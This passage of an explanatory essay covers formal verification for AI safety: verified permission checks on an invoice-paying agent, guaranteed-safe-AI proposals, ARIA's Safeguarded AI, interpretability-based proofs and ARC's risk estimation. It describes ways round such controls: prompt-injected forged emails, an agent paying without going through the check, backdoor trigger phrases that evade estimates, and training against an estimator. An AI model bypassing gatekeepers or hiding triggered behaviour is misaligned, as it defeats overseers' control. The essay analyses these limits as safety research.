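If the radar and the laser are both within half a metre of the true distance, the median of the three readings is too, whatever the camera's reading. If the camera's reading lies between the other two, it is also within half a metre of the true distance. If it lies outside them, the median is one of the other two. For example, if the radar and laser give 20.3 m and 19.8 m and the camera gives 55 m, the system uses 20.3 m.

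Both guarantees hold in 35% of the simulated situations, and the proof settles the distance estimate there, so the tool could run all its simulations on the other 65%. After eight hours it had established, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. The same amount of testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55%, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. In a second study, of a drone that flies along a wall in the wind, the proofs covered 53% of the situations, and the result was 99.81% with them and 99.61% without. Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, whereas the researchers had taken a long time to write the car proofs by hand.

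Even with the improvement, 94.59% leaves room for failure in about one situation in 18, which no regulator would accept for emergency brakes. Vin and colleagues call both studies simplified. Their "camera" reading is the true distance plus a little random noise, so the experiment involved no neural network. They also assume how accurate the radar and laser are, and that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of cases. The percentages apply to the simulator, and the researchers leave the difference between simulation and real roads to future work.

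Dividing the system into contracts should help most after engineers retrain the network, because they then have to repeat only the tests of the network's own contract, not those of the whole car.

### An agent behind a permission check

The same reasoning applies to a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as sending emails or paying bills. It has no physics, but developers can put a small verified program between the model and the outside world. Imagine an agent that handles a company's invoices under this rule:

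```
allow pay(supplier, amount) only if
    the supplier is on the approved list, and
    amount + total already paid today <= 500 euros
```

A proof can show that the company never pays out more than 500 euros a day through this program, whatever text the model produces, even if someone has tricked it. The second condition has to limit the day's total. If it only limited each payment to 500 euros, the agent could make twenty payments of 499 euros in a day without violating it.

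As with the braking filter, the theorem's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the facts the check receives, which here come from the approved list instead of a sensor. If the agent can edit the list, a forged email announcing a supplier's new bank account could lead it to add a thief's account, and payments to the thief would then pass the check. The agent must also have no way to pay that bypasses the check. If it can run arbitrary commands on a computer that stores the bank password, it could pay without calling the checked payment function.

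Even with a correct list and no way to bypass the check, the agent can pay a genuine supplier for chairs that never arrived. The developers could prevent that mistake by requiring a matching delivery record, but no such condition can establish whether the company needed the chairs. A rule like "never reveal anything confidential" is even harder to enforce, because the agent can paraphrase a secret in countless ways, and "confidential" is as hard to define with a formula over words as "pedestrian" is with a formula over pixels. The check can enforce a substitute, such as a rule that the agent never emails anyone outside the company after opening certain files.

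Refusing an action is usually the safe fallback. But if the agent has cancelled a flight and the check then blocks the payment for its replacement, the traveller is left without a flight. To prevent this, the developers would have to treat the cancellation and the new booking as one action, so that the check approves or refuses both.

Only testing can assess the quality of the permitted actions. If an agent handles 3,000 independent trial invoices without a foolish payment, the 95% upper bound on the rate of foolish payments is again about 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000 invoices. This bound assumes that real invoices resemble the trial ones. If a fraudster learns which wording misleads the model and sends it every time, the bound no longer holds, but the limit of 500 euros a day still does.

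## Whether a large trained model could be proved safe

A limit of 500 euros a day is easy to state and prove, but it rules out only one kind of harm. An agent that stays within the limit could still leak medical records, or tell a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas. Some researchers aim to prove a much broader theorem, that an AI system won't cause unacceptable harm in the world.

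### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently powerful AI should have to provide guarantees of this kind. Their scheme has these components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

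The scheme needs a world model because a specification limited to inputs and outputs can't express most kinds of harm. A rule can cap a recommended dose at 50 milligrams, but whether 50 milligrams harms the patient depends on the patient's body.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, or a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that limit, if the estimate converges with more computation. The proof doesn't have to be about the network's weights if a verifier can show that each output is acceptable before anyone acts on it. The network can then remain a black box, as it does behind the switches and filters of the previous section.

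They consider testing insufficient for the most dangerous systems. ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers don't prove that a bridge will stand; they calculate loads from approximate models and add a margin, so the comparison supports careful modelling more than it supports proof.

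### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence, because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

In their plan, AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms, then rewrite them as proof-carrying code. Special hardware runs only code that has a valid proof. In their example, terrorists want to use AI to design and release a virus. The design program, the data centre, the chip factory, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any of these points.

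Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They call this view controversial. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that ordinary code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tesla replaced 300,000 lines of code with a neural network, which is a small piece of evidence for his view. Hatfield-Dodds isn't hostile to verification, and he maintains Hypothesis, a library that about a million developers use to test whether programs have stated properties.

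### The argument and its premises

Both proposals rest on an argument that can be written like this:

1. People can specify the harm they want to rule out.
2. The world model is accurate in every respect that matters to the specification.
3. Someone can find a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.
4. The system in use is the system in the proof.
5. Therefore, the system in use doesn't cause that harm.

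The conclusion follows from the four premises, but it can be false if any premise is false. Bentley's proof about binary search was valid, but the program still failed because the second premise didn't hold for its arithmetic. The impossibility theorems discussed earlier don't refute the third premise, because they don't rule out a proof about a particular system.

### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange specifications on a scale from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete description of what people want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as keeping a drone inside a stated area, are at level 3. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine what some of its terms refer to. For example, a formula could mention pedestrians, and the theorem would hold for whatever the network classed as a pedestrian.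 It would not cover a child in a costume whom the network failed to recognize as one.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a simpler proxy that is easier to formalise.

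Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with problems that have clear specifications and leaving requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. They think it quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years. Even with that code, a lock that opened only for the correct code would have met its specification.

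Harm to other systems is harder to specify than a program's own behaviour. Suppose an agent sends ordinary requests to a hospital's old database, and an unknown bug makes the database delete its records. To rule this out, a proof would need an accurate description of the database, including the bug, and of every other machine the agent might reach. Forbidding all contact with other machines would prevent the agent from doing its job.

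### Making the world model accurate enough

Critics of the two proposals object that a proof applies to a symbolic description, and that people have never had a complete one for a situation involving human bodies, crowds or economies. Carmakers have spent heavily on autonomous vehicles and use formal methods on parts of them, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers verified software for the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their result concerned bugs in the program and didn't show that the landing would succeed.

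DNA synthesis is the most disputed case. Tegmark and Omohundro want any program that designs biological molecules to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds loosely estimates that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics point out that in 2022 a leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

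A narrower requirement is much easier to prove. Proving that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, for example, would need no model of the human body. But the theorem would no longer be about harm, and it wouldn't cover a new virus or a known one changed enough to escape the comparison.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within them. But they acknowledge that perfect physics wouldn't be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on how human cells are built, and someone has to find that out by observation.

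One reply to the broader objection that the world is too complex to model is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For an ε of one in a million and 1,000 steps, that is 99.9%. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 864,000 steps a day, so its guarantee for a full day is only 42%. Both figures also depend on someone establishing that ε is one in a million.

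Nobody can predict people precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a whole set of behaviours, with a proof that covers all of them. A car's model might assume that any pedestrian near the kerb could step out at any moment, at up to a running pace. The proof would then not depend on predicting which pedestrians will step out, but the car would have to drive very slowly past every bus stop. Cautious models of other drivers make the safety switches described earlier similarly conservative.

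Another reply is that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner has to predict only the route it takes and can correct its mistakes on the way, while a safety proof has to cover every possible route.

Finally, they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds replies that someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing the dangers that worry them and examining why each would or wouldn't occur. Explicit assumptions are useful because engineers can test them separately, for example by checking that a sensor is wrong by at most half a metre. But the assumption may still be false, and a road test can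 also expose a fault that depends on something nobody thought to write down.

Omohundro has answered critics by saying that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, instead of having to verify whatever system they happen to find. Programmers can likewise avoid the halting problem by writing programs that plainly stop. This is a strong reply where the designer controls the surroundings. The developers of seL4 could decide how programs on one computer communicate, and a manufacturer can choose a simple lock over a complicated one. The reply is weaker where the surroundings can't be redesigned, as with the human immune system or the millions of old machines already connected to the internet.

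### Finding the proof

The AI-written software proofs of 2026 strengthen the third premise. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it the two really hard steps, and listed encrypted communication among the early targets. The proof about Signal's library came three years later. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) divides the labour as the Signal project did, so that people write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs.

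The premise is much less secure for a large network. A proof about ordinary code can follow the programmers' reasons for organising it as they did, but training produces billions of numbers without explanation, and nobody knows whether a proof of useful length exists. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools, and the 2026 competition results described earlier support this view. He also raises the problem of rounded arithmetic.

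His objection doesn't apply to designs that check each output instead, but those designs depend heavily on the specification and the world model, which are their only means of distinguishing a good output from a harmful one.

Making proofs easier to produce leaves the first two premises no better supported. An AI can draft a definition of harm or a model of a power grid, but a proof checker can't verify that either is right. Critics predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proving theorems than with modelling the world. The projects of 2026 fit that prediction, because they all dealt with software whose behaviour people already knew how to describe.

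### Matching the proof to the system

A laboratory that buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof of safety still has to know that the machine it receives matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden components. Checking this fully might require taking the machine apart. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence of a match, because the company could prove a theorem about one model and run another.

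Engineers can close part of this gap between what was proved and what runs. A processor can check a cryptographic signature before it runs a program, to confirm that the file is the one that was verified. Theorems about compiled code, like those about Signal, also rule out differences introduced by the compiler. But engineers must still trust the hardware that checks the signature, and further training produces a new network that the old proof doesn't cover.

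Users can also change the system without changing the program. A verified planning tool might only be able to print advice, but Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. A loop that does this takes a few lines of code and turns the tool into an agent. The theorem about the tool remains true, but it covers only the program that prints text, not the agent.

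Hatfield-Dodds nevertheless wants verification to be part of the range of safety work, and he broadly favours using AI to write verified software. He rejects the claim that this could replace research on making capable AI systems safe. The four premises support his distinction. People can make a good case for all of them when the software is a cryptographic library, but there is not yet an adequate specification against which to prove that a general assistant will never harm anyone.

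### What became of Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple launched it and was its first director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's proposed actions.

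The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the applications side of the programme, which has nine teams across the UK. One Oxford group planned to develop safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid. Power companies had not adopted the technique the group was studying because it lacked safety guarantees.

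Dalrymple then cancelled a competition to develop specialised machine learning for the programme, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI had improved faster than he expected, so he thought ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools that help AI agents build models and proofs.

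Ammann, the new director, gives a second reason in the revised plan of May 2026: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems but let existing projects finish, and it made cybersecurity its main application.

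Under its latest call for proposals, ARIA funds teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the politics, not a failed experiment, so none of this shows that a gatekeeper can't work. The programme is now concentrating on problems with a comparatively small world model, such as one covering a processor, a network connection and an attacker with stated powers. Power grids and medical devices remain on Ammann's list of later targets. According to the plan, trust rests more on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and part of the budget goes on tools that help people examine those.

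### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Some researchers are trying to strengthen the third premise for the trained model itself through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. If they understood the method a network had learned, they might be able to prove something about its behavior on every input without testing each one.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested ways to prove a model's accuracy on 151 very small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models got 99.92% of inputs right on average. Because there are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, the researchers could find the true accuracy by trying every one and compare it with what shorter proofs could establish.

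The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. Given 12, 9, 40 and 5, the model puts nearly all its attention on 40 and outputs 40.

The researchers used this knowledge to write 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation on a model's weights that produces a number, together with a mathematical argument that the model's accuracy can't be lower than that number. These are some of the average results:

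| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all sets of three | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses a theorem about this type of transformer. By the theorem, the model is right on 12, 9, 40, 5 if it is right on simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last one and use at most one other number, such as 12, 12, 40, 5 and 9, 9, 40, 5. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million. The saving would be far greater for longer inputs, because there are about 10^36 possible inputs of 20 numbers.

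The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum. The cruder method takes the lowest value of each term separately, ignoring how the terms are related, as interval arithmetic did on the two-neuron network. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss of precision by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimum.

Proofs that used more understanding of the model were shorter but usually gave looser bounds, because each simplification ignored some small effect and the proof then had to allow for the worst that effect could do. Among short proofs of the same type, however, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that followed the simple rule more closely. Gross and colleagues describe the evidence for both relationships as suggestive. If they hold more widely, the tightness of a proof could measure how well people understand a network, which interpretability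 researchers have found difficult to measure.

A lower bound on average accuracy also doesn't guarantee safety. A bound of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify the inputs that produce them, so an attacker could search for those inputs.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that small approximation errors add up. A short proof replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices (tables of weights) separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became useless. A large language model has many more layers where this can happen. None of the later GPT-2 projects described above produced a sound theorem about the complete original network.

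### Estimates that can be revised

Worst-case reasoning can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof that uses no other facts has to allow for a total error of 100, because all the errors could have the same sign. If the signs are independent, like coin tosses, the total is typically about 1.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to reason in this second way. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in 2022. In a heuristic argument, one presumes that quantities are independent until someone shows why they aren't, and then revises the estimate.

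For example, suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for 1 input in 1,000. If we presume the signals are independent, we estimate that both are on for 1 input in 1,000,000. Now suppose someone shows that both signals respond to the same word, so they always turn on together. The estimate rises to 1 in 1,000. A proof from the original facts could show only that the danger occurs on at most 1 input in 1,000, but no later discovery about the signals could overturn that bound.

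Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause catastrophe. The estimate is meant to account for failures too rare for random tests to reveal. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) settled on the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs from its weights at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers. ARC believes that such an estimate exists for every network architecture, at least on average over random networks of that type. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, calls this a conjecture.

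Calculating a neuron's average output can take much less computation than estimating it by sampling. If a ReLU receives a normally distributed input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 random inputs to bring the typical error down to 0.001. Each neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of many such outputs. If those outputs are roughly independent, the sum is also close to normally distributed, so the same kind of formula gives an estimate for that layer. The approximation improves as the number of neurons in each layer grows.

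The Alignment Research Center's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain networks made of layers like those above. For wide networks, the method was more accurate than sampling both in theory and in experiments.

Random weights are the easiest case for a presumption of independence, because training has not yet arranged them to work together. ARC acknowledges that the method must handle trained networks before it is of practical use, and describes this as the next step in its post on the result. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's returning executive director, calls the research programme an ambitious bet.

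Even a successful estimate would carry no guarantee. If two signals are linked and nobody has noticed, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, with no sign of the error in the result. Someone could also plant a link on purpose, for example by training a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase. Random inputs almost never contain the phrase, so a correct estimate of the average risk would be tiny, but anyone who knew the phrase could still trigger the behaviour every time.

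Defenders of estimates can reply that a guarantee may be too weak to be useful. The cruder of the two short proofs guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy for models that were right 99.9% of the time, and an estimate could have been much closer. This justifies using estimates where proofs give almost no information, but not for the 500-euro daily limit, where a proof is available and a thief would look for exceptions.

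Training a model against the estimate makes errors in the estimate more likely to matter. If developers keep adjusting a model until its estimated risk is low, the result may be a safer model, or one whose dangerous signals are linked in a way the estimate doesn't account for. AI systems that searched for Lean proofs found flaws in the checker for a similar reason. Lean's developers could repair each flaw and rerun the old proofs, because a sound checker never accepts a false statement. A heuristic estimator has no such standard, because by design it can be wrong when nobody has yet pointed out the link. ARC's plan therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate even when models are trained against it. ARC's 2026 result doesn't yet cover trained networks.
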